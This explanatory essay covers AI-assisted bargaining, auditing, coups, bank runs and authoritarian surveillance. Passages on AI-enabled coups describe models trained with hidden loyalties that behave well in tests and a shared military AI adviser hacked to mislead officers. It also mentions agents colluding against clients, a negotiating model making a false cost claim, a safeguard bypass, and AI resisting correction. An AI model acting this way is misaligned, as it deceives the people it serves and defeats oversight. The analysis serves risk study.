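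Forethought thinks today's models are already good enough to help people reach agreements. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment whose organisers plan to give attendees AI agents that introduce them to each other, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. Privacy is the harder problem, because a registry of people's private wishes would be very useful to a police state, but a completely secret one would help criminals find each other.

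The last tool is a confidential AI auditor, which would check promises that the other side can't check itself. The sealed devices described earlier check only one narrow fact about computing power, but the auditor could answer broader questions by reading contracts, accounts and emails. Two organisations would hire it jointly and agree on the questions. It would examine all of one side's data, ask for anything that seemed to be missing, and report its conclusions and how good its access had been. The operator would then delete the data.

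Forethought considers AI auditing technologically difficult because the most useful versions would have to be extremely reliable. The audited side controls what the AI sees, so it could show the AI false records. Forethought therefore suggests, as one starting project, building an AI system that tries to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one. A state could also keep a forbidden project on computers it never showed the auditor, so a treaty would still need physical inspections.

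### Krier's case for bargaining over everything

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines what would happen if everyone had an AI agent to bargain for them. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute themselves. Krier thinks governments impose blunt rules largely because millions of people can't bargain with one another directly.

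In his example, a child on your street has asthma, so the residents' AI agents charge delivery trucks to use the street. Each truck's agent pays or finds another route, while a neighbour in labour passes for free. If a factory wants to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents can immediately form a coalition and name a price. Obadia (2026), a programme thesis for a British public research agency, describes a similar future in which AI agents negotiate and verify agreements for people.

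Before anyone can bargain, however, the law has to establish whether the truck is allowed to drive or the residents are entitled to clean air. Krier accepts that this is a political choice, and that a poor farmer may sell his right to clean air cheaply only because he needs the money. He also accepts that a terrorist with a pathogen will not bargain, so a state would still have to deal with the destructive technologies that worry Bostrom.

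Rich people might also have better agents. Krier suggests that governments provide basic ones, much as they provide public defenders. Everyone would then have an agent, but some people could still have stronger ones. A reader's comment on his essay warns that someone with a stronger agent might cheat the payment system or bribe the people who enforce it.

Krier's answer to people who hold out for an absurd price is less convincing. He wants homeowners who face a developer to state privately the least they would accept, and software to turn their answers into one offer at the same price for each owner. He says nobody would gain by exaggerating. But suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30. A price that satisfies all of them has to be at least 30. If the third owner claims 40 and the developer can afford 120 in total, each owner gets 40. If the developer can afford only 100, the exaggeration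 prevents a deal that would have benefited everyone. Krier also proposes an annual fee based on the price each owner claims, which would discourage exaggeration but would also penalise people who really love their homes.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a deeper problem, in which each company gains by automating even though its automation harms the others. Free and instant negotiation would not help, because the companies would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. A court could enforce an agreement against the companies that signed it, but each company would prefer to stay out while the others signed.

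### A limit that no mediator can remove

Private information also limits what bargaining can achieve. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item and cannot be sure that a worthwhile trade exists. They proved that no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens if both sides take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises them.

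Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an item at somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A mediator asks each for a figure and sets the price halfway between the two if the buyer's is higher. A buyer who values the item at 0.8 and a seller who values it at 0.6 could trade at 0.7 and gain 0.1 each. But the buyer can lower the price by naming less than 0.8, and the seller can raise it by naming more than 0.6. If both expect this of each other, the buyer does best by bidding 2/3 of its value plus 1/12, and the seller does best by asking for 2/3 of its value plus 1/4. The buyer therefore bids about 0.62, the seller asks for 0.65, and they don't trade.

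With these bids, the two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The probability density of a gap of size *d* is 1 − *d*, so the average possible gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The average gain they capture is the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of what is possible. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but those are the trades with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no self-financing procedure does better in this case.

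A mediator can make honesty each side's best strategy by charging the buyer the seller's stated value and paying the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither side can then improve its price by lying. In the example, however, the buyer pays 0.6 and the seller receives 0.8, so the mediator has to pay the other 0.2. On average, this subsidy equals the entire gain from trade.

A more intelligent mediator would face the same problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, notes that such failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of capability, so general progress in AI may not solve them. But evidence can help. If an auditor could confirm that the buyer's value was above 0.5 and the seller's below it, a fixed price of 0.5 would always work. An auditor could more realistically verify a factory's costs, which leave records, than how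 much suffering a government would accept in a war.

### Whether honesty or repeated dealing softens the limit

The proof assumes that both sides misstate their values as cleverly as possible. Real people often don't, which can leave them better off. The table shows average results when the mediator sets the price halfway between the two figures.

| How the parties bid | Share of possible gains captured | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
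|---|---|---|---|
| Both honestly | 100% | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Buyer strategically, seller honestly | 89% | 0.111 | 0.037 |
| Both strategically | 84% | 0.070 | 0.070 |

Honesty is best for the pair, but each side gains by being the only one to shade its bid, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Forethought hopes to design mediators that make it hard to work out when lying would help. That might work with people, who can't easily calculate the best bid, but it is less likely to work with AI delegates trained to get the best result for their clients. If everyone used such delegates, the parties could drop from the first row of the table to the last. In a negotiation between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Who Should Know What?*, one agent made a false claim about costs.

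Repeated dealing can encourage honesty if the deals are many and varied. If two companies trade 100 different items, a mediator who knows the usual spread of values could let the buyer report a low value for only about ten of them. The buyer would then do best to use those reports on the items it values least. But if the buyer's value stays the same from one deal to the next, repetition can give it more reason to lie at the start, because a buyer that admits today that it badly needs a part will pay more for it every month. A peace settlement is often a single deal with no close precedent, so there is no series of varied deals to encourage honesty.

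### Agreements that harm everyone else

Forethought acknowledges that the same tools could help cartels, criminal gangs and coup plotters, who also need to find partners, bargain and check promises. The discussion so far has assumed that agreement is good.

Faster checking can be enough to make a cartel stable. Suppose ten companies keep prices high and each earns 1 in every period between checks. A company that secretly undercuts the others earns 10 until the next check, after which the cartel collapses and nobody earns anything. Cheating is unprofitable only if the market has at least a 0.9 chance of lasting another period. If it has a 0.5 chance of lasting another year, it has a 0.84 chance of lasting three months and a 0.94 chance of lasting one month. The cartel therefore survives if its members check on one another monthly, but not if they check quarterly. A confidential auditor could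 let them check every day without revealing anything to a competition regulator.

AI matchmaking could also help people organize a coup. If a plotter has to approach ten officers and each has a 10% chance of reporting him, he has a 35% chance of not being reported. If AI picked out sympathetic officers and cut the risk to 1% each, his chance would rise to 90%. Dissidents under an oppressive regime would benefit in the same way.

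AI agents might also coordinate with one another against the people they work for. Hammond and colleagues treat this collusion as one of the main risks of having many advanced AI systems, along with conflict and failures to coordinate. For instance, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent could agree to terms that suit neither client. The danger is greater if both agents run on the same model, since they could share the same flaw.

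### Whether the safer versions can be singled out

Forethought replies that people should speed up only the versions of these tools that help society protect itself more than they help attackers. It argues that coordination may be almost essential for handling advanced AI safely, that someone will build these tools anyway, and that some uses, such as open facilitation, have little potential for abuse. It says it isn't yet sure which versions are best. Some restrictions seem possible, but each has drawbacks.

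| Tool | Harmful use | Possible restriction | What the restriction costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | An organiser steers the group | Participants can see how the AI reached its summary | Some people speak less frankly |
| Arbitration | Criminals enforce their contracts | The AI accepts only contracts that a court would recognise | No help where the courts are corrupt |
| Matchmaking | Gangs and plotters recruit | Filters limit who can find whom | Dissidents can't find each other either |
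| Confidential auditing | Cartel members prove they are keeping prices high | A public register lists who hired the auditor and why | Secret peace talks can't use it |

Choosing which agreements AI should help with is easiest for facilitation and hardest for confidential auditing, which is also the tool that rival states most need. A public register would suit arms treaties, which governments usually announce, and would keep out price-fixing rings, since registering would expose them. Early talks between enemies often depend on secrecy, so they could not use the register.

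Companies will pay for AI tools for negotiation and matchmaking, so it is plausible that someone will build them anyway. That is also a reason not to spend public money on speeding them up. Forethought expects markets to neglect tools for diplomacy, decisions by whole societies and confidential monitoring, so public and charitable funding would make more difference there.

For now, each member of a cartel has to trust whoever runs the auditor, and a respectable company would refuse the job. The members could run an open-weight model themselves, but each would suspect the others of tampering with it. Forethought's more ambitious designs would let the parties verify the hardware and software without trusting any outsider, which would be extremely useful to both rival states and cartels.

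## When central information systems become targets or common points of failure

An AI auditor or mediator is useful because many parties let it see what they hide from one another. That access also makes it worth capturing. Whoever controls it has concentrated informational power, which is control by one person or a small group over the systems that inform or watch other people. A system that many people rely on can also fail them all at once, and its owner or a government can switch it off.

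### Control as a prize

The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of fights over something valuable. Two equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. If one spends *x* on the fight and the other spends *y*, the first wins with probability x / (x + y). Neither gets its spending back, so the first rival's expected gain is:

V·x / (x + y) − x

It keeps spending until one more unit would add only one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when V·y / (x + y)² = 1. Equal rivals spend the same amount, so *x* = *y* and each spends V/4.

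If control of a system is worth 10, two rivals each spend 2.5, for a total of 5. If it is worth 40, they spend a total of 20. Each still has an even chance of winning, so neither gains anything from the extra 15. More rivals make this worse. When *n* rivals compete for control worth V, total spending is V(n − 1)/n, so four rivals for a prize of 40 would spend 30.

The model leaves out courts and elections, which can shrink the prize, *V*, the difference in value between winning and losing. Suppose a party gains 40 by running the national system that checks taxes and benefits. If courts guarantee the losing party's supporters fair treatment worth 30, the parties are fighting over only 10. Regular elections have a similar effect because they limit how long the winner keeps control. If control is worth 10 per term, the parties are fighting over 10 when elections are held on schedule, but over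 40 if the winner can cancel the next three.

Some of the spending may also be useful, such as a campaign that informs voters. And a contest with little spending can still be unsafe. If one rival's money is four times as effective as the other's, the two spend only 12.8 in total on a prize of 40, but the stronger rival wins 80% of the time.

### How a minority can seize a country

People who plan coups have long treated information systems as targets. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains why in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince every soldier that the coup has already succeeded by capturing a radio station, announcing that the generals support them and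 occupying a few important buildings.

Plotters can also summon the senior officers, declare that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait for objections. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support it. A tenth of the army can defeat the rest this way, even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know that their colleagues would resist too. Plotters need each opponent to feel alone, which is the opposite of the effect that a crowd in the main square has on citizens.

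Military coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution. Davidson thinks these countries are less well protected against executive coups, in which a sitting leader removes the limits on his power step by step, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. His main example is Venezuela, which had been a healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020.

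Even successful plotters need other people to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the new rulers gave power back.

### What AI could change

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove these obstacles, even in established democracies. The paper considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking, and describes such AI as far beyond the systems of 2025. It identifies three risk factors.

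Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. An AI workforce loyal to a leader might do neither. For example, a head of state might insist that military robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. If the designers were under pressure from a foreign threat, they might never have settled what the robots should do when his orders conflict with the law. The robots might then help him stage a coup.

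A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and one of them might eventually control an army's drones. It would behave well in tests and reveal its loyalty only when he gave the order. Developers can already train models to deceive users, but Forethought considers this deception basic and easy to detect.

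A few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better at hacking or strategy than anyone else's. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability. The people with access could then hack into an army's autonomous weapons, or secretly design and build their own.

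These risk factors can reinforce one another. In one of the report's scenarios, most of the army relies on the same AI adviser. A few officers with sole access to the best hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone that a coup has broad support. This serves the same purpose as the captured radio station, but it may be more convincing because each officer hears the news privately from a source he trusts. If the army used several independent advisers, the plotters would have to corrupt all of them or risk contradictory answers.

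Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, another interview with Davidson, puts the chance of any of this happening at about 10% over the next 30 years, or about 0.35% a year if the risk were the same every year. There is no good record from which to calculate such a figure. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but they were most common in countries without strong democratic institutions, and the plotters needed human soldiers.

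### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

| Risk factor | Main safeguards that Forethought proposes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI workforce | Train AI to follow the law, and divide command of military AI among several people | The law may be unclear in a constitutional crisis |
| Hidden loyalties | Let outside auditors examine the model, its training data and its code; use several AI developers for military systems | The auditors' own AI may be weaker than the developer's |
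| Exclusive access | Share the most capable systems with auditors, legislators and other independent groups | More people could misuse or leak them |

Some of these measures are ordinary security practice. For example, a developer can compute a digital fingerprint of a finished model, store copies of the fingerprint in several places and check later that the model still matches. A mismatch would show that someone had altered the model after training. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty inserted during training, so developers would also need several people to review the code.

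Dividing command works only if the commanders are independent. Suppose a large deployment of military robots requires three officers' approval, and each officer has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order. All three would approve it only 0.8% of the time. If the president could fill the posts with loyalists who each had an 80% chance of approving it, this would rise to 51%.

A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may also be powerful enough to remove the safeguards first. Forethought accepts this but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. Legislators and companies that benefit from shared access would resist losing it. Many leaders might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so safeguards could prevent attempts even if a determined plotter could defeat them.

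Forethought adds that even powerful people should support safeguards while they don't know who will be in a position to seize power. This argument is persuasive for rival companies with similar prospects, but much less so for a president who already controls the national AI project.

Critics also object that a leader who fears an AI-enabled coup might put his own allies in charge of the AI companies, which would make a coup by his side easier, or speed up AI development to get ahead of rivals. The usual reply is that only one small group can win such a contest, and today's allies may fall out, so almost everyone does better by joining a broad coalition to prevent anyone from seizing power. In the contest model, the coalition makes the prize harder to win instead of competing for it. But its members still have to trust one another, and the temptation to defect grows with the value of control.

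A coup carried out with AI could make it easier for AI systems to seize power for themselves. Most people would oppose the coup's leader, so he would have to rely on AI with few humans to supervise it, and a system with its own aims could most easily betray him under those conditions. Some people who worry more about AI takeovers than human coups overlook this when they argue that a coup could lower the overall risk by ending reckless competition between AI developers. Audits for hidden loyalties would help against both human coups and AI takeovers because they look for hidden aims of any kind.

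Another suggestion is to train AI to recognise and resist illegitimate orders without a human's permission. This would help against a corrupt general, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct. If the AI wrongly judged a lawful government illegitimate, it might resist attempts to correct it.

### Why one person's exit encourages another's

Central systems can also cause instability without anyone attacking them, as bank runs show. Suppose 100 investors each own one share of a fund that holds 100 bonds. An investor who leaves now gets 1. Each bond will pay 1.1 next year, but the fund can sell it for only 0.8 today. To pay one departing investor, the fund has to sell 1.25 bonds, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

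| Investors who leave | Bonds left | What each remaining investor gets next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 75 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 25 | 0.69 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |

Each investor who leaves gives the others more reason to leave. Staying is better only if fewer than about 27 investors leave, so everyone may stay or everyone may run, depending on what they expect the others to do, even though the bonds are equally sound in both cases. A bank is in a similar position when it has to sell long-term assets cheaply to repay depositors.

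The fund could remove the incentive to run by paying departing investors only 0.8, the price of the bond it sells. Those who stayed would then get 1.1 however many people left. Regulators use the term "swing pricing" for a milder version of this rule. It protects investors who stay but penalises someone who needs the money for an ordinary reason, such as a medical bill.

This kind of model shows why runs are possible but explains little about how people come to share the same expectations. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulates that process. Language models play depositors who differ in how much risk they accept and how much they rely on other people's opinions. They exchange messages over a network modelled on Twitter activity in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The simulated banks pay withdrawals from cash first, then by selling assets at a discount, and can process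 only a limited number at a time.

AI could make bank runs much faster. If the number of people withdrawing doubles each time depositors react to news, it grows from 100 to over 100,000 in ten rounds. That takes ten days if people react once a day and ten minutes if AI agents react once a minute. A central bank that needs a weekend to arrange an emergency loan could stop the first run but not the second. To stop the second, it would have to agree the terms of its lending in advance, much as exchanges set up circuit breakers.

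### When AI agents manage the money

The European Central Bank (ECB), citing work by the economist Jon Danielsson, describes AI as increasingly embedded in financial decisions. Whether this makes panics more likely depends partly on the type of AI, according to *Ex Machina*, a 2025 study published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. The study placed AI investors in a simulated mutual fund with incentives like those in the table. Each investor could leave early for a smaller, certain payment or stay for a return that depended on the economy and on how many others left.

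Co-author Sophia Kazinnik describes the experiment in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025). Some of the investors used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions many times and learns to prefer those that have worked best. The others were language models that read a description of the situation and reasoned about what to do. The researchers varied how much the investors knew about the economy and how risky the final payment was, then compared the investors' decisions with economic theory.

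The Q-learning investors acted together but often left when they should have stayed. The problem was worst under uncertainty, even in cases where uncertainty shouldn't matter in theory. Kazinnik says they wrongly learned to leave because staying sometimes paid nothing.

For example, suppose staying gives a reward of 2 in 70% of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of 1.4, while leaving always gives 1. A program starts with the correct estimate of 1.4 for staying, but moves that estimate halfway towards each new result. A single zero lowers it to 0.7, so the program switches to leaving. If it never tries staying again, its estimate will not be corrected.

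The language models' decisions were closer to what the theory predicts, and they handled uncertainty well. As the fund's assets became harder to sell, the number of models that left rose smoothly instead of jumping. However, their predictions of one another's behavior differed, so some left and others stayed in the same situation. Kazinnik considers them safer for financial stability but less predictable as a group. Clearer information made their decisions more stable.

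These results are a reason not to treat "AI investors" as a single risk, but they come from a simple game in which investors could only stay or leave. Real funds borrow from one another, and their managers may use several kinds of AI at once. Kazinnik wants to study such mixtures next, and warns that agents that behave well individually can still produce a bad result together.

### Many institutions, one mistake

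Correlated failure happens when many institutions fail at once because they rely on the same system. Suppose 20 hospitals use AI to decide which patients need urgent care, and each hospital's system fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, two or three hospitals will occasionally have trouble on the same day, but the chance that ten do is practically zero. If all 20 share one system, they all fail together on three or four days a year. The average hospital has the same number of bad days either way, but when all 20 fail together, patients can't go to another one instead.

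A shared system may still be worth having if it is much more reliable. If it fails on 0.1% of days, each hospital has a tenth as many failures. But about once every three years, all 20 hospitals would lose the system on the same day, so they would need a way to work without it.

The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, argues that reliance on a few AI providers could lead people and companies to make the same move at once, causing bank runs or flash crashes. The Stanford-hosted study gives some reason for doubt, since its language models differed on whether to leave. But they differed because they made different predictions about one another. If every model misread the same accounts, they might all make the same mistake about a bank.

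Using models from several companies helps only to the extent that the models make different errors. Suppose three models each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, and an institution follows the majority.

| How the models' errors are related | Two given models are both wrong | The majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 2.8% |
| Half of each model's errors are common to all three | 5.3% | 5.8% |
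| Identical | 10% | 10% |

An institution can therefore test how well using several models protects it by asking them all the same questions and counting how often they get the same ones wrong. Each model's accuracy score would not show this, because it is 90% in every row.

Developers train their models on much of the same text, which is a reason to expect some overlap in the models' errors. Traits can spread through that text, as the "Sydney" personality did. None of the three models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises made concessions, but the simulation's rules may explain that. A test with known correct answers would give stronger evidence of a common error.

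The same problem affects Forethought's proposal that AI systems from different developers monitor one another for hidden loyalties. This works if the other systems can detect a flaw in one of them, but it fails if they all learned from the same compromised model or if attackers can use the same weakness against each.

### Nineteen days without a model

Users can also lose access to a system because of someone else's decision. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

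According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., took effect immediately, and did not explain the security concern in detail. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the dispute. The company agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

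The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The model returned with a stricter filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Users in other countries lost the model and then got a different version, with no say in either decision.

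The damage was probably limited, because few organisations could have built an important service on a model that had been public for three days. A similar order against an older and more widely used model would be more serious. Dagens' *Europe's AI dream hits a US roadblock*, citing the broadcaster TV 2 Denmark, reports that the Danish government expects AI to save at least 50 million hours of public-sector work by 2035. If offices cut staff accordingly and then lost access to the AI, they could not quickly do that work by hand. Denmark's digitalisation minister, Christina Egelund, said the country had "rather naively bought into platforms that we do not control ourselves."

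Organisations may not know how much they depend on a model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that export controls could affect any internal tool or AI agent that automatically sends requests to a restricted model. A company might have to stop using a program that sorts its invoices because a foreign employee can use it.

### Ways to depend less on one supplier

European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* agreed that the suspension was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted a joint European programme to build models and design chips, comparable to the creation of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with models like Fable. He preferred to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats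 over trade.

A contract with the supplier alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic obeyed the order despite objecting to it. Röttger's trade threats are meant to influence the American government, but in a crisis it could still decide that security mattered more. European models would avoid the need to rely on American commitments, but Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity generation.

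Companies have their own reasons not to wait for European models. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites an EU estimate that the bloc relies on foreign providers for over 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, and found that most European firms still put performance and speed ahead of independence. This can be sensible for a single firm, since a 19-day interruption may cost less than years of using a worse model. But the firm does not bear the harm to everyone else if a whole country's hospitals and banks stop at once.

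Buying from a second supplier is cheaper than building one, but it may protect less than it seems to. If two suppliers each have an independent 2% chance of failing a customer in a given year, the chance that both fail is 0.04%. If there is also a 1% chance that one government will stop both, the chance of losing both rises to about 1%. This is a realistic concern for customers of two American companies. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI also faced a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

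A model that an organisation runs on its own computers is a better backup against such orders, because nobody can switch it off remotely. It could be less capable than the usual model as long as it can handle essential work. But Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that companies may stop releasing open-weight models, so Europe could not count on newer ones. An organisation also has to practise changing over to the backup, since one that staff have never used may fail in an emergency.

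### How widely to share access

Restricting access to a dangerous system keeps it from attackers but gives more power to the people who still have it. Sharing it more widely has the opposite effects. Suppose a system creates a 10% chance of a coup if only one group has access, and this falls to 10% / *N* if *N* independent groups can check one another. Each group also has some chance of misusing the system or losing it to a thief. With invented figures for three kinds of ability, the sum of the two risks is:

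| Groups with access | Strategic advice (0.001% misuse risk per group) | Hacking (0.1% per group) | Weapons design (1% per group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 9.6% | 63.5% |

For hacking, ten groups are better than one or a hundred. The best number is higher for strategic advice and lower for weapons design. The calculation assumes that a coup and an act of misuse are equally bad, so someone who fears one much more than the other would choose a different number.

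Forethought similarly recommends sharing strategic advice widely while keeping military research among a few people supervised by several government bodies. It recommends giving hacking abilities first to the people who protect critical systems, then to others once those defenders have fixed the worst weaknesses. OpenAI's staged release of Astra's cyber abilities resembles this approach, though the company itself chooses who gets access.

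If nobody were allowed access, someone who got around the restrictions would be the only person with the ability. A single national AI project could guard its models better against foreign thieves and reduce the pressure to race, but it has a related weakness. A hidden loyalty in its models could spread to every ministry and army unit that used them, and no other developer would know enough to check the project's work. Letting several companies sell the project's models would give customers a choice of supplier, but wouldn't protect them from a flaw in the models.

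The number of groups also overstates the protection they offer if they are not independent. Ten agencies that answer to one president give a thief ten places to steal a model, but they may be no better than one agency at preventing a coup by that president. Forethought therefore wants to include auditors, legislators from all major parties and, for some abilities, allied governments. Those governments would need copies they could run themselves, because they would have little power to check Washington if it could quickly cut off their access.

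## Whether AI makes authoritarian rule more durable or more brittle

To keep power, a ruler who has seized it needs to know what his subjects and officials think. But the more they fear him, the less they tell him, so he can't know whether they support him or only pretend to. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. AI could make the problem worse, or it could help the ruler survive despite it.

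### Why revolts come as a surprise

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, use the economist Timur Kuran's term "preference falsification" to describe how citizens feign loyalty while hiding their grievances. If everyone does this, a regime can look secure until shortly before it falls.

Suppose all 100 people in a town hate the governor. One will protest alone, a second will join if she sees one protester, a third if he sees two, and so on, so the whole town ends up protesting. If the second person instead waits for two protesters, and nothing else changes, the first protests alone and goes home, and the town looks loyal. A secret survey would find the same hatred in both cases. To tell them apart, the governor would have to know how many protesters each person needs to see before joining, which people may not know about themselves until a protest starts.

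The political scientist Henry Farrell cites East Germany before the fall of the Berlin Wall and Tunisia before the Arab Spring as examples of hidden anger turning a crisis into a collapse. Rulers know about this danger, and Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that some quietly run opinion polls that only officials can read, or let people send in petitions. They want to learn what the public thinks without letting the public learn it too, because common knowledge of discontent brings out crowds.

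### Learning from frightened people

The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI would favour dictatorships, because a central government could finally use all the data it collects. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argued nearly the opposite, because officials whose careers depend on a statistic will falsify it, and a system trained on false statistics gives false answers. Democracies have biased data too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose the errors. In a dictatorship few people dare to, so the system may keep confirming what the regime already believes.

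An invented example shows how such an error can grow. Two districts are equally discontented, but by chance one of them produced 60 of last year's 100 reports of disloyalty. Informants in both districts file reports at the same rate, so if the police divide their informants 60 to 40, next year's reports split the same way and seem to confirm the first figures. If an AI system instead allocates informants in proportion to the square of each district's reports, the split becomes 69 to 31 the next year and 84 to 16 the year after, and the ruler grows more certain that the other district is loyal.

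Farrell concedes that the 2022 essay offered plausible claims more than proof. He points to a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who used 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a Chinese company's model that scores how politically sensitive posts are. Because citizens censor themselves, the posts contained too little open dissent for a model to learn from. Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter made the model significantly more accurate. In a later paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem": the more a government represses people, the less its AI can learn from what they say.

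Foreign data is only a partial remedy. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, notes that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that are rare on foreign platforms, and cites simulations in which the added data did not make up for the bias. Law is an exiled Hong Kong activist with an obvious interest in the answer, but some of his examples show censorship working and others show its limits. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality. Jokes about it spread on Chinese platforms, but censors soon suppressed them. One user found that even a private message containing the word "immortality" never reached his colleague. A new keyword is easy to block once censors notice it. The blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in November 2022 were harder to censor because they had no words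 to block.

### Where to set the alarm

Anastasopoulos and Lian describe another problem, which would remain even with honest data. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a cut-off. A low cut-off helps the police catch more opponents, but they also punish more innocent people, who then have a grievance. They argue that regimes swing between low cut-offs and high ones, which spare the innocent but miss real opponents.

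The main example is China's "health code", which gave each person a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. A red code could confine someone to their home. Some people got red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Anger at the restrictions grew into protests in several cities that November, and on 7 December the government abruptly lifted many of the rules. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

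The episode supports the claim that surveillance can create the anger it is meant to contain. It is weaker evidence that the regime is brittle. The economy was also under strain, so the protests may not have been the main reason for the reversal. The government also dropped the hated policy within weeks and stayed in power, which suggests resilience.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also say that better AI can't solve the problem, because real opponents are so rare that most alarms will be false, as in Bostrom's imagined surveillance system. They claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but a lower error rate does. In a population of a million, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% would cut false alarms from about 10,000 to about 100. Their better argument is that a regime may never reach such a low error rate, because people change their behaviour once they learn what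 the system flags.

### What language models change

The 2022 essay appeared before ChatGPT, when most discussion of AI was about programs that learn to sort posts or faces from labelled examples. Large language models learn from a vast range of text, so they depend less on what one regime's subjects dare to write. They can also read far more local reports, complaints and private messages than any ministry could.

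This should help a ruler catch lying officials more than it helps reveal what silent citizens think. If a governor reports that his county is calm, an AI system can compare the report with phone records that show 5,000 people outside his office. The political scientist Molly Roberts, interviewed by Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, says AI could free a government from relying on human agents who have their own reasons to distort the truth. But phone records show where people are, and reveal little about what they would do if the police stopped obeying orders. And people who know the state reads their messages will be as careful in private as in public.

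Roberts's co-author Jennifer Pan is unsure whether AI will even make information easier to sort, because the same models also produce far more text to sort. China's models are also limited because the government requires companies to censor them. Pan asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about tickets and opening times for a section of the Great Wall. The whole conversation disappeared when its answer mentioned Mao Zedong. A ministry could presumably get a version without that filter, but Pan points out that the Chinese text these models are trained on is already censored and contains propaganda.

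Human analysts also remain involved in the surveillance systems that China exports. According to leaked documents that Law describes, AI flags suspicious users and traffic, and the analysts check the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 weakens the part of the "spirals of delusion" argument about dishonest officials, but leaves the part about citizens who hide their views largely intact. None of this evidence measures whether any leader is better informed than before.

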